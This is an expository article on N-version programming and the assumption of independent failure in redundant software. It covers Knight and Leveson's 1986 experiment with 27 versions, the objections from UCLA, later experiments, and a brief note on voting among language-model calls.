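# Common-mode failure and the limits of design diversity in N-version programming

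## N-version programming and the assumption of independent failure

N-version programming is a way of building software that keeps giving correct answers when part of it is wrong. Several programmers or teams, working separately, each write a program to the same specification. These programs, called versions, run side by side on the same inputs, and another program, the voter, outputs whatever answer more than half of them produce. An engineer who builds such a system assumes that the versions will seldom be wrong together, and so needs to know when a second, separately produced answer adds assurance and when it only repeats the first one's mistake.

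The problem of shared errors is older than computing machines. In the early nineteenth century, "computers" were people who worked out astronomical and nautical tables by hand, and they often checked a table by comparing it with another. In *The Calculating Engine*, an 1834 Edinburgh Review article on Charles Babbage's calculating machine, the science writer Dionysius Lardner described how two tables could agree on the same error (some editions name Babbage as the author). The same six errors appeared in thirteen sets of logarithm tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, in six more from continental cities and in one printed in Chinese, because publishers had copied one another back to a table of 1628. People working separately could also make the same mistake. Two people who each computed a star catalogue for the Astronomical Society gave the star χ Cephei the same wrong position,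 digit for digit. Francis Baily, who suspected an error, recomputed the position and at first got the same wrong figure.

Lardner thought separate computers were the best check on errors of calculation, especially if they used different methods. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, quotes Lardner's sentence saying this as the first suggestion of multi-version computing, but omits the next sentence, in which Lardner adds that computers working separately often "commit precisely the same error".

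### Three copies of a circuit, three copies of a program

N-version programming descends directly from triple modular redundancy, a hardware technique. An engineer builds three copies of a circuit, feeds them the same inputs and adds a voting circuit that outputs the value on which at least two copies agree. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962), Lyons and Vanderkulk studied a hypothetical computer with voting circuits at a low level inside the machine. They used an IBM 704 to simulate random component failures and compared the result with calculations from a simplified model. NASA engineers writing about spacecraft computers later described the scheme as popular.

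Triple redundancy works in hardware because physical faults mostly strike one copy at a time. If a component burns out in one circuit, the other two keep working, and the first failure does not make a simultaneous second one more likely. There are exceptions even in hardware. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson cited an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

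Programs do not wear out, so their faults are design faults, mistakes made in specifying or writing them. These faults are present from the start but cause no failure until some input triggers them. As Avizienis notes, copying a program copies its faults too. Three copies of a deterministic program return the same output for the same input, so if one is wrong, all three are, and voting cannot detect the error. The tripled system fails exactly as often as a single copy. Voting can protect against design faults only if the program is written more than once.

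### The method of Chen and Avizienis

Algirdas Avizienis began looking for a software counterpart to triple redundancy at UCLA in 1975, and first called it "redundant programming". He and Liming Chen published the method as N-version programming in 1977 and 1978, with results from two sets of independently written programs, one of 27 and one of 16. The method already had separate people write functionally equivalent programs from one specification. Three further rounds of experiments at UCLA refined the procedure.

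1. A coordinating team issues the specification. It fixes what the program must do and leaves the method open as far as possible, since every hint about method narrows the range of solutions the programmers will try. It also fixes comparison points (Avizienis calls them cross-check points), places in the computation where every version must hand over certain results in an agreed format.
2. N teams each write a version and have no contact with one another. They send their questions in writing to the coordinating team, which replies to one team or to all. The aim is to close what Avizienis calls "fault leaks", routes by which the same mistake could reach two teams: a casual conversation, a flawed manual, a faulty compiler that both use. Where practical, the teams also use different algorithms, programming languages and tools.
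3. All N versions run on the same input under an executive program, which keeps them in step and collects their results at each comparison point.
4. The voter looks for a consensus, allowing for small numerical differences, and passes it on. The executive can also reset a dissenting version to the state that the others share, so that it can rejoin. If there is no consensus, the system follows a rule that the specification laid down in advance, such as a safe shutdown.

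With only two versions, the voter can detect a disagreement but cannot settle it, so the system needs a safe state to fall back on. Avizienis acknowledges that if most of the versions hold the same erroneous state, the reset in step 4 spreads the error to the correct version.

Avizienis called it a "fundamental conjecture" that having programmers work independently would "greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in two or more versions. The conjecture is about faults, and it does not quantify the reduction. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, distinguishes it from a much stronger assumption. The weaker assumption is that programmers who work apart will make different mistakes, which keeps simultaneous failures down. The stronger one is that the versions fail independently in the statistical sense, so the probability of two failing together is the product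 of their separate failure probabilities. Only the stronger assumption allows anyone to calculate the reliability of the voted system from the reliability of its parts.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose that each of three versions fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p, that the failures are independent and that the voter itself never fails. The system fails when at least two versions do. There are three ways to choose which two fail while the third succeeds, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. Adding these gives

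3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.001 this comes to 0.000003 − 0.000000002 = 0.000002998. A single version fails once in a thousand inputs and the voted system about once in 334,000. With five versions, the system fails when at least three do, and the leading term, 10p³, gives a failure rate of about one in a hundred million. The approach is attractive because programmers find it extremely hard to reduce a single program's failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million, and voting appears to achieve the same reduction.

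Knight and Leveson give the usual rule of thumb that the system's failure probability is proportional to the Nth power of a single version's. That exponent applies to a system that fails only when all N versions fail. With majority voting, the exponent is the smallest number of versions that forms a majority, which is 2 for three versions and 3 for five.

A majority vote among three versions helps only if each version is right more often than not. If the versions fail independently with probability p, the triple fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is less than p when (1 − p)(1 − 2p) > 0, which for 0 < p < 1 means p < ½. At p = 0.4 the triple fails with probability 0.352, slightly less often than a single version, but at p = 0.6 it fails with probability 0.648. The same threshold applies to hardware that wears out. Once components pass the age by which half of their kind have failed, three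 under a vote are more likely to have failed than one alone.

The system's reliability also depends on the voter, and Lyons and Vanderkulk assessed the effect of imperfect voting circuits. If a voter gives a wrong result once in 100,000 inputs, the system in the example above fails about 13 times in a million, more than four times as often as with a perfect voter.

Two versions with a safe fallback give a wrong output only if both fail. If failures are independent, the probability of this is p², about a third of the triple's. However, the pair stops whenever its versions disagree, which happens on about one input in 500 at p = 0.001.

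### Faults, failures and wrong answers that agree

This arithmetic concerns failures. A fault is a defect in a program's text, while a failure is a wrong output, or no output, on a particular input. Versions with different faults in unrelated pieces of code can still fail on the same input. Suppose three programs return the day of the week for a given date. The first version's author believed that every fourth year is a leap year, which is wrong for 2100. The second version looks years up in a table that ends at 2099. Both versions fail on 1 March 2100, the first by returning Tuesday when the day is a Monday and the second by crashing. This is a coincident failure, meaning that two or more versions fail on the same input, whatever the cause.

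With a correct third version, the voter in this example receives one Tuesday, one crash and one Monday, so it finds no majority and can raise an alarm. If the third author had also assumed a leap year every fourth year, two versions would return Tuesday and the voter would accept it without raising an alarm. Identical wrong outputs are thus more dangerous than wrong outputs that differ. When the output is a single yes or no, any two wrong answers are identical.

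Researchers disagreed about whether an N-version system has failed when its versions produce no majority. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that such a system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors at the same time. In 1990 Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a system which delivers nothing when an output is due has also failed, citing the IEEE's definition of failure as the inability to perform a required function. The formula 3p² − 2p³ follows their usage and counts the case without a majority as a failure. This is cautious for a system with a safe state, where stopping may do no harm, but it is the only sensible way to count failures in a system that has to keep an aircraft in the air.

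Bishop applies the same formula to faults. If a proportion f of all versions are fault-free, a randomly drawn triple has at least two fault-free members with probability f²(3 − 2f). Such a triple masks every failure of its third member, however the faults in the other versions are related. The probability is 97% at f = 0.9 but only 50% at f = 0.5. The calculation gives no assurance for programs so large that every version has some fault, which are the programs engineers most want to protect.

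Separate authorship and statistical independence are also different things. Separate authorship is a fact about how people wrote the programs, and a project manager can arrange it by keeping the teams apart. Statistical independence is a property of how the finished programs behave: learning that one version has failed on an input leaves the probability that another fails on it unchanged. Suppose that two versions each fail on 1,000 of a million inputs. Under independence they should share about one of these failures. If the same awkward inputs defeat both, they may share all 1,000, though their authors never exchanged a word. When redundant parts fail together more often than independence predicts, because something they share affects them all, engineers call it common-mode failure. (Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper uses the phrase more narrowly, for identical incorrect outputs on the same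 input.)

Knight and Leveson doubted that keeping programmers apart was enough to make their versions fail independently. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as boundary conditions. Isolating programmers doesn't remove this cause, because it lies in the problem and in how programmers think about it. Independence therefore has to be measured on running programs, and when Knight and Leveson measured it in 1986, the 27 versions in their experiment did not fail independently.

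### Two savings that rest on the same assumption

Advocates also hoped to save money. Avizienis suggested in 1984 that versions produced without verification and validation testing might be combined into a highly reliable system at lower cost. Knight and Leveson report a proposal to go further and buy the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

The reasoning is sound if the versions fail independently. A tester needs about 3,000 random tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a program fails on fewer than one input in a thousand, and about a million to show directly that a system fails on fewer than three inputs in a million. Under that assumption, 3,000 failure-free tests of each of three versions would support the second claim. An engineer who will not assume independence has to test the voted system as a whole, which removes most of the reduction in testing.

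Several researchers also proposed a way to avoid working out the correct output for every test case, which is slow and expensive. They would run two versions on many inputs, assume that both are correct wherever they agree, and investigate only the disagreements. This method finds any failure that occurs in only one version, but it misses identical wrong outputs, the one kind of error that the voter also misses once the system is in use. Knight and Leveson note that two earlier N-version experiments had checked their programs this way, so errors common to both versions could have gone undetected.

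Neither saving follows from the fact that diversity helps somewhat. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that diversity can be expected to bring some gain in reliability over a single version, but no agreement on the size of the gain, which a designer who wants to cut testing needs to know.

Large language models have revived the question of independent failure. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, suggests that program-writing models may not need to become as reliable as compilers if vendors make sure the models' mistakes are not correlated. Developers also use voting outside programming, making several replicate calls to a model with the same question and taking the most common answer. Replicate calls fall somewhere between three copies of one program and three programs written by separate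 teams, because random sampling lets the answers differ but the same trained model produces them all. When developers split a long piece of reasoning into many calls, those calls may also read the same written store of definitions and methods, and an error there could reach all of them. As with programs, whether a vote among such calls is as reliable as 3p² − 2p³ implies depends on how often the calls are wrong together.

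## The Knight–Leveson experiment and the dispute over it

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test whether separately written versions fail independently. Earlier experimenters had found faults that several versions shared, and Kelly and Avizienis had reported 21 related faults in one study. None of them had set out to test independence, so nobody could draw a sound statistical conclusion about it from their data. Knight and Leveson presented their first results at a symposium in June 1985 and published the full paper in January 1986.

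### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The problem came from an aerospace company. Each program has to decide whether radar echoes come from a threatening object and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor missile. The input is a set of up to 100 points in a plane and a long list of parameters. The program first tests fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the answers in pairs with "and" or "or", according to a table in the input, and signals a launch only if every combination that matters for that input is true. A run produces 241 yes-or-no results: a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15, and the launch decision. In service the program would output only the launch decision, but the specification required the other 240 results as intermediate steps.

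Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, all taking graduate or final-year computer science classes, each wrote one version in Pascal. Of the 26 who filled in a questionnaire, 21 had less than a year of programming experience outside their studies and two had more than five years. According to their work logs, they spent an average of about 48 hours reading the specification, designing the program and debugging it (the sum of three published averages).

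Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Students emailed questions about the specification, and if a question exposed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. They could use any reference book, because two firms working separately might also consult the same one. The specification had been used in an earlier experiment with three versions at the Research Triangle Institute, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it to remove the ambiguities found there. In that experiment, rounding could also make programs that agreed in substance differ in the last digits, so that one appeared to have failed. Knight and Leveson therefore required all 27 versions to share one supplied function for comparing real numbers.

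Each student received fifteen inputs with their correct outputs for debugging, and the finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson drew a different set for each program, since a single set would have removed the same faults from all of them and made the accepted programs look more independent than they were. Passing the test ruled out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1.5%, and a program that failed on 1% of inputs had a 13% chance of passing.

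Knight and Leveson checked each version's results against those of a 28th program, which they called the "gold program". The Research Triangle Institute had written it in FORTRAN and run it on several million test cases. Knight and Leveson had it translated into Pascal and reviewed the translation line by line in a structured walkthrough. Between May and September 1984 they ran all 28 programs on one million random inputs, using fifteen computers at Virginia and at NASA's Langley Research Center. They recorded a failure whenever any of a version's 241 results differed from the gold program's, or when the version hit a run-time error such as taking the square root of a negative number. A version could therefore fail on an input and still make the right launch decision.

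### What a million inputs showed

Individually the programs were good. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Most of the students had underrated their own work: the 21 who guessed at their program's reliability gave figures from 0.75 to 1.0. The worst version failed 9,656 times, which is about half of the 18,962 failures that the 27 versions had between them. (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a repeat with programs written by language models, gives 24 as the number of 1986 versions that failed at least once, but the original table of failures lists 21.)

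Knight and Leveson found that two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two versions failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343, four on 242, and five or more on the remaining 119, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

These counts also provide a check on the reference program. If it had been wrong on an input where the students' programs were right, all 27 versions would have appeared to fail. No more than eight versions failed on any input, so at least nineteen matched the reference program in all 241 results on each of the million inputs. An error in the reference program could have gone undetected only if at least nineteen students had made the same error. Knight and Leveson thought a fault common to all 28 programs very unlikely, and pointed out that it would only add to the shared failures they had found.

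Some versions written at different universities failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson expected critics to attribute shared failures to classmates, who had the same teachers and might have talked, and published a table of the failures that each Virginia version had in common with each Irvine version. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those inputs. Version 7, also from Virginia, failed 71 times, and Irvine versions 12 and 14 both failed on all 71 inputs. Other pairs shared no failures. Irvine versions 21 and 24 failed 92 and 260 times, but never on the same input as a Virginia version.

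In the published tables, the inputs on which both versions of a pair failed, summed over all pairs with one Virginia and one Irvine version, total 1,773, where independence predicts about 59. For pairs from the same university the total is 2,777, where independence predicts about 69. Versions from different universities therefore failed together about 30 times as often as independence predicts, and versions from the same university about 40 times as often, so three thousand miles of separation made a small difference at most.

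### Rebuilding the test of independence

Some coincident failures would occur even if the versions were independent, and Knight and Leveson had to work out how many. Their model gives each version i a fixed probability pᵢ of failing on a random input, which they estimated from its count of failures. Under independence the probability that no version fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

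The probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

because for each version the term takes out its factor for succeeding and puts in its probability of failing. Two or more versions fail with the probability that remains, 1 − P₀ − P₁. The published failure counts give P₀ = 0.981165 and P₁ = 0.018708, which leaves 0.0001268. In a million inputs, independence predicts about 127 on which two or more versions fail. The observed number was 1,255.

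| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 983,539 | 981,165 |
| One | 15,206 | 18,708 |
| Two | 551 | 126 |
| Three | 343 | 0.45 |
| Four to eight | 361 | about 0.001 |

The first two observed figures follow by subtraction from the published totals, and the right-hand column is calculated from the model. Exactly two versions failed together about four times as often as independence predicts. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, while the model predicts less than one in the whole experiment. There were also more inputs than expected on which no version failed, because the failures were concentrated on a few inputs.

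To test whether chance could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson treated the number of coincident inputs, K, as a binomial variable and computed how many standard deviations it lay from its expected value:

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

with n = 1,000,000 inputs, P the probability that two or more versions fail, and K = 1,255. The standard deviation is about 11.3, so z = (1,255 − 126.8)/11.3, or about 100.2. Knight and Leveson published 100.51, which corresponds to an expected count of about 126 and may reflect slightly different rounding of the failure rates. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level. About 153 coincident inputs would have done it.

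With a million inputs, even a slight dependence would produce a large z, so the size of the effect matters more than the significance level, and here the effect is tenfold. The model treats the estimated failure rates as exact, but the million inputs determine the larger rates to within a few per cent, and errors of that size could not bring the predicted 127 anywhere near the observed 1,255. The test does not show whether any particular pair of versions failed independently. Of the 90 pairs that combine a Virginia and an Irvine version, each with at least one failure, 54 had no failure in common. The dependence came from a minority of pairs, and a project manager choosing versions in advance could not have known which ones.

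### What voting bought

Voting still reduced failures in the experiment, even though the versions did not fail independently. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a three-version system. The ratio is about 17, but this is rough because the second figure has only one significant digit. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives less rounded averages for the same data, 0.00069833 and 0.00003667, and a ratio of 19.

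The three-version failure rate can be checked from the counts of coincident failures. The 27 versions form 2,925 possible triples. If exactly two versions fail on an input, the 25 triples that contain both also fail, one for each possible third member. If eight versions fail, 588 triples fail. Multiplying the number of inputs of each kind by the number of triples that fail on each such input, then adding the results, gives 107,324 triple failures in a million inputs. That is 36.7 per triple, which agrees with the average that Littlewood and his co-authors report. The same method works for other system sizes.

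| System, averaged over all choices from the 27 versions | Failures per million inputs, observed | Failures per million inputs, under independence |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| Three versions, majority vote | 36.7 | 1.09 |
| Five versions, majority vote | 9.6 | 0.0016 |
| Two versions, both failing | 13.0 | 0.36 |

All the figures in this table are calculated from the published counts. The average triple was about 19 times as reliable as the average version, whereas independent failures would have made it about 640 times as reliable. Going from three versions to five cut the failure rate by a factor of less than four, instead of the factor of about 700 expected under independence. The independence formula therefore underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 34 with three versions and about 6,000 with five, so its error grows as the system becomes more expensive.

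One program failed 9,656 times and accounts for half of all the failures, so it strongly affects the average. When Littlewood and colleagues removed it from the data, the average single version failed at a rate of 0.000354, about half as often as before, while the average triple barely improved, to 0.0000317. The gain from voting fell from a factor of 19 to 11. Much of the gain in the full set therefore came from outvoting the worst program, which is useful when nobody knows which program that is. Compared with the median version, which failed 97 times, the average triple is only about 2.6 times as reliable, and eight of the 27 versions were more reliable alone than the average triple. A buyer could not have identified those eight from the acceptance test, since a version that fails 97 times in a million passes 200 random inputs 98% of the time.

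Knight and Leveson related a million test inputs to operating time by treating each one as an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them take about twenty years. Over that time the average single version would fail about 700 times and the average triple 37 times. A triple whose versions failed independently would fail about once.

No input in the experiment caused more than eight versions to fail, so any 17 of the versions, where a majority is nine, would have voted correctly every time. Knight and Leveson wrote more generally that a larger N might reach the required reliability, provided that the designer predicts it with a model that allows for coincident errors. They also doubted that many projects could afford even three versions of all their software.

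### The limits that Knight and Leveson set

Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independence does not hold "for the particular problem that was programmed". They did not know whether the result would extend to other programs and asked for further experiments. The versions ran from 327 to 1,004 lines, far shorter than most real-time systems, and many faults in large systems arise where components connect, so the findings apply to redundant versions of small critical pieces. The programmers were students, though Knight and Leveson noted that many had worked professionally and that the most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a version that shared several faults with others.

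They also wrote that the result means an N-version system may be less reliable than the theory predicts under independence, not that the method fails to work or that nobody should use it. In the manuscript of the paper, Knight and Leveson suggest deferring the method in crucial systems until more evidence is available. Their published conclusion, as they quoted it in 1990, limits this advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence. The narrower advice follows from the data. The broader advice would also have covered designs that made no such assumption, such as the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, where two programs check each other and a disagreement disconnects the system.

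### Objections to the process

Nearly all the criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Joseph criticized the experiment in his 1988 dissertation, *Architectural issues in fault-tolerant, secure computing systems*, which was mainly about computer security. After nearly five years, Knight and Leveson replied publicly, quoting the critics' papers passage by passage.

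Avizienis argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming. He regarded the method as a rigorous development process and said that Knight and Leveson had measured only their own "casual programming process and their classroom programmers". He wrote that their paper did not document rules of isolation or a protocol for communication, and that their specification lacked the essential attributes of one written for N versions, though he did not name the missing attributes.

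Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's own published definition of the method. Their paper describes a ban on discussion between the students, with questions submitted in writing and answers sent to everyone, which is close to what Avizienis asks of a coordinating team. However, the students had no formal reviews during development and could freely use reference books, whereas Avizienis would want common flaws in manuals ruled out. Conversation between classmates cannot explain why a Virginia program and an Irvine program failed on the same 323 inputs, but a shared textbook or habit of thought might. Professional programmers also learn from the same textbooks, though, and isolation rules cannot undo what they learned before the project.

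The definition also calls for different algorithms, languages and tools wherever practical, and the critics have a better case on this point. All 27 students wrote in Pascal, and nobody assigned them different algorithms. The experiment therefore tested diversity left to chance among programmers working separately, not forced diversity, in which a manager imposes the differences. Knight and Leveson acknowledged this in 1986, concluding that relying on random chance for diversity may not be effective and that designers might need to look for common failure modes and design them out.

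In their reply, Knight and Leveson said they believed their versions differed widely in structure, algorithms, data structures and length, because the specification contained nothing about how to solve the problem. They also questioned the diversity of the programs in the later UCLA experiment. Those six programs were in six languages, but their 64-page specification prescribed exact algorithms for many basic operations, and the UCLA team concluded that it had overspecified part of the design. Programs that follow the same steps may not be very diverse, even in different languages. Neither side had a measure of diversity, as Knight and Leveson admitted, so this part of the argument rested on opinion.

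Avizienis and Lyu conjectured that rigorously applying their process would have removed most of the faults in the 1986 versions before acceptance. This may be true, but it concerns how many faults remain, while independence concerns whether the remaining faults cause failures on the same inputs. A better process could produce programs that fail ten times less often but still fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson asked for controlled experiments that would develop the same application under different procedures and compare the coincident failures, and they said that no such data existed.

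### Objections to the testing and the scoring

Joseph thought that an acceptance test of 200 cases was far too small and that random inputs were not a suitable way to test life-critical software. Avizienis and Lyu also called the testing apparently inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had confused different parts of the experiment. The students tested their own programs. The experiment then used the 200 inputs to check that each program was good enough to include, and few programs failed. The million inputs simulated years of use and followed a usage pattern that people at Boeing considered realistic. Knight and Leveson agreed that the procedure fell short of what life-critical software needs.

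The evidence is mixed on whether heavier testing would have removed the shared failures. Knight and Leveson cited a study of eight versions by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, who found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggested that this was because testers may overlook the same cases as programmers. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, a study of twenty versions, gives the critics more support. Extensive system testing of those versions identified 61 distinct faults, of which seven (under 12%) showed any positive correlation, whereas about half of the faults in the 1986 versions involved two or more programs. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have found them. Two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification, which testers working from the same specification may well misread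 too.

The experiment doesn't show how strongly much better tested programs would depend on one another. Littlewood and colleagues found in preliminary modelling that dependence between versions can rise or fall as the versions become more reliable, and thought it very hard to predict which will happen in a particular case. An engineer therefore can't assume that the gain of 19 applies to programs a thousand times more reliable, and has even less reason to apply the formula that assumes independence to them.

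The critics also objected to the scoring. Joseph claimed that versions which fail without agreeing have not defeated the vote. Kelly raised the related point that Knight and Leveson had compared all 241 results as one block, so two versions that were wrong about different conditions would count as failing together, although a vote on each result separately would have corrected both. This concern was reasonable, but Knight and Leveson reported that they had repeated the voting result by result and that the outcome was identical to the one they had published, citing a master's thesis by A. J. Margosis at Virginia.

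The repeat voting also answers most of Joseph's objection in this case. Each of the 241 results is a yes or a no, so two versions that get the same one wrong always agree. If voting result by result changed nothing, the versions that failed together must have gotten mostly the same results wrong. His distinction would matter more for a program that returns numbers.

Avizienis and Lyu also mistakenly claimed that the experiment had used one yes-or-no variable to represent all 241 conditions, and so had detected failures too coarsely. According to the 1986 paper, Knight and Leveson compared all 241 conditions individually.

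### Scale, students and rival results

Avizienis and Lyu called the Knight–Leveson problem small, since its specification was six pages long and it could be solved in 327 lines. Their own six-language experiment had a 64-page specification and needed at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson reported that their programs averaged 554 lines, excluding input and output statements, and that the Pascal program from the UCLA experiment had 1,288 lines, of which 491 were executable statements. In software engineering a medium-sized program has 50,000 lines or more, so by that standard the programs in both experiments were small. Knight and Leveson's specification was short because they had removed everything about method, as Avizienis recommends.

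The program's small size limits how far the result extends, as Knight and Leveson said in 1986, but it does not explain the result away. Nobody has offered a reason why people in Virginia and California would fail on the same inputs when writing a short program but not a longer one. Avizienis does propose that a function with a very simple specification is a poor candidate for N-version programming, because it leaves little room for diversity. But the launch problem was not simple in that sense, since 21 of 27 students got some part of it wrong.

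The complaint about using students as programmers applied to both sides. Avizienis and Lyu noted that theirs worked in pairs for twelve weeks on a full-time salary, while each Virginia or Irvine student wrote a program alone as a class project. Knight and Leveson could not see why pay or two more weeks would make programmers less likely to make similar mistakes, and suggested that students' mistakes might even be more random than professionals'. They also reported that an Irvine participant with over ten years of professional scientific programming wrote a version whose failures correlated with those of a version by a Virginia student with no professional experience. One pair proves little about professionals in general, but it goes against the idea that inexperience caused the dependence.

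The critics' other main argument was that their own experiments had come out differently. Kelly wrote that the independence assumption can hold if developers follow best practice, and cited the six-language study, whose team had reported one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance. Knight and Leveson objected that this counts faults, while the question is whether failures coincide. Fault counts were a poor guide to failures in their own data, where version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, and version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times. They also found that many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated. Nobody could say whether the six-language programs failed independently, because no one had published the analysis.

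Joseph claimed that UCLA's experiments had not found failure rates as high as those in the 1986 paper, but the rates UCLA had published were higher. In Kelly's experiment with 18 versions, the average version failed on 27% of the test cases, though Knight and Leveson acknowledged that he might have chosen difficult ones. A NASA-led group that included Kelly ran the statistical test on twenty versions of another program and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. That result also answers Avizienis's objection to the word "experiment", which he said implied a procedure that others could repeat.

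The two sides were defending different claims. Knight and Leveson pointed out that nobody can test Avizienis's conjecture about identical faults because it is not quantitative. They instead tested the precise claim that versions fail independently, which some practitioners had assumed and much of the discussion implied. Their result does not refute his conjecture, and the 19-fold gain over a single version might even support it, but the result does refute the calculation that engineers had hoped to base on the conjecture.

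Avizienis considered it premature to extrapolate from numerical results while the N-version process was still developing, although he judged that by 1990 it was ready for practical use and quantitative predictions. Joseph wanted evidence from real systems and pointed to the Airbus A320. Knight and Leveson found it odd to consider numerical extrapolation premature but not the use of N-version programming in aircraft. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, requires failures of critical systems to be "extremely improbable", in practice no more than one in a billion hours of flight. Knight and Leveson knew of no demonstration that N-version programming could guarantee this.

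## Other experiments and archives of human-written versions

Knight and Leveson's result came from one small problem, which students solved in a single language. Other researchers tried different problems, teams and processes before and after 1986. UCLA ran three experiments, NASA ran one at four universities, and an archive of contest programs later let researchers study thousands of versions of the same program. In 1990 Knight and Leveson compared the UCLA and NASA figures with their own. The last column below is 3p² − 2p³, where p is the average version's failure rate.

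| Experiment | Versions | Test inputs | Failure rate, average version | Failure rate, average three-version system | Three-version rate under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, 1978 | 7 | 32 | no figure | 0.10 | – |
| Kelly, 1983 | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| UCLA/Honeywell, 1987 | 6 | 1,000 | no figure | no figure | – |
| NASA, four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
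| Knight and Leveson, 1986 | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.000001 |

### The UCLA programs

Chen tested only seven programs, four of his original 16 and three that he and Avizienis had written, on 32 inputs. Systems of three versions failed on a tenth of the inputs. Independent versions would each have to fail about 20% of the time to produce that figure, but Chen gave no failure rate for single versions, so we can't tell from his data whether they failed together more often than chance predicts. He also could not have measured a failure rate below about 3% with only 32 inputs.

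Kelly issued the specification in English, in a formal language called OBJ, and in PDL, a notation close to program code, so an ambiguity in one specification would mislead only some of the programmers. He collected 18 programs averaging 300 lines. Bishop finds that formal notations reduce mistakes caused by vague or incomplete specifications. He is less sure about using several specifications at once, because they may not describe the same program.

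Voting cut the average failure rate in Kelly's experiment from 27% to 20%, close to the 18% expected if the versions failed independently. The versions may have failed almost independently, but voting helped very little, because when programs fail on a quarter of their inputs, two of them will often fail on the same input by chance. The evidence for independence is weak, though, since 100 inputs, possibly chosen for their difficulty, would not reveal moderate dependence.

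The UCLA/Honeywell study came closest to the process that Avizienis recommends. Six pairs of programmers wrote an automatic landing program for an aircraft, each pair in a different language. After the team had removed 82 faults and accepted the programs, 1,000 test inputs exposed five more faults, two of them identical, and code inspection exposed another six, all different. Another identical pair had been found before acceptance, so there were two shared faults in total. Bishop attributes both to procedural problems, namely illegible text and a specification change that was not followed. UCLA then revised its rules to prevent these problems.

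Avizienis and Lyu saw a major disagreement between this low count and the 1986 result. As Knight and Leveson objected, however, fault counts do not measure independence. The 1,000 inputs were also too few to test independence well. If two versions fail together on one input in a thousand on average, there is a 37% chance that a run of 1,000 inputs will include no joint failure.

Knight and Leveson also drew a warning from the fault counts. Two of the 82 faults before acceptance were identical, compared with two of the 11 that survived it. One pair in each group is too few to establish a trend, but a higher share of identical faults among the survivors is what one would expect if testers found faults partly by comparing the versions with one another, since comparison exposes the faults that versions do not share.

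The process also made the versions more alike. Resetting a failed version to the state of the others works only if all versions keep the same state variables. Some programmers had added variables of their own, and the versions then disagreed, so UCLA added a design rule forbidding such "underground variables". Such a rule helps the system recover, but it removes some of the freedom that was supposed to produce diversity.

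### NASA's twenty versions

NASA's experiment addressed more of the objections to the 1986 design. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* describes how twenty teams of two, at four universities, worked under controlled conditions. Each program had to process raw data from a redundant set of motion sensors of the kind fixed to an aircraft's frame, detect which sensors had failed, and compute the acceleration from the rest. Sixty programmers helped develop and certify the versions. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published the analysis in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. They used a model that allows for dependent failures to estimate how often multi-version systems fail, and compared the estimates with those for single versions and with what independence predicts.

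The versions did not fail independently, but secondary accounts differ on how much voting helped. Knight and Leveson's figures imply that the average three-version system was about 30 times as reliable as the average version and failed about twice as often as independence predicts. Bishop gives a factor of only 4, which implies that the average three-version system failed on about 0.0015 of inputs, some 14 times as often as independence predicts. Bishop's figure is safer to plan with because he cites the 1991 article and describes its estimate as statistically unbiased, while Knight and Leveson cited a 1989 report that NASA had submitted for publication.

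An average is also a poor guide to how a particular triple will perform. Bishop reports that between 60% and 80% of the possible triples masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less. Ten of the 20 versions had no known fault, so half of all triples contained at most one faulty version, which the other two could outvote. The poor triples combined versions with nearly identical faults, which Bishop attributes largely to programmers misunderstanding the specification or the problem.

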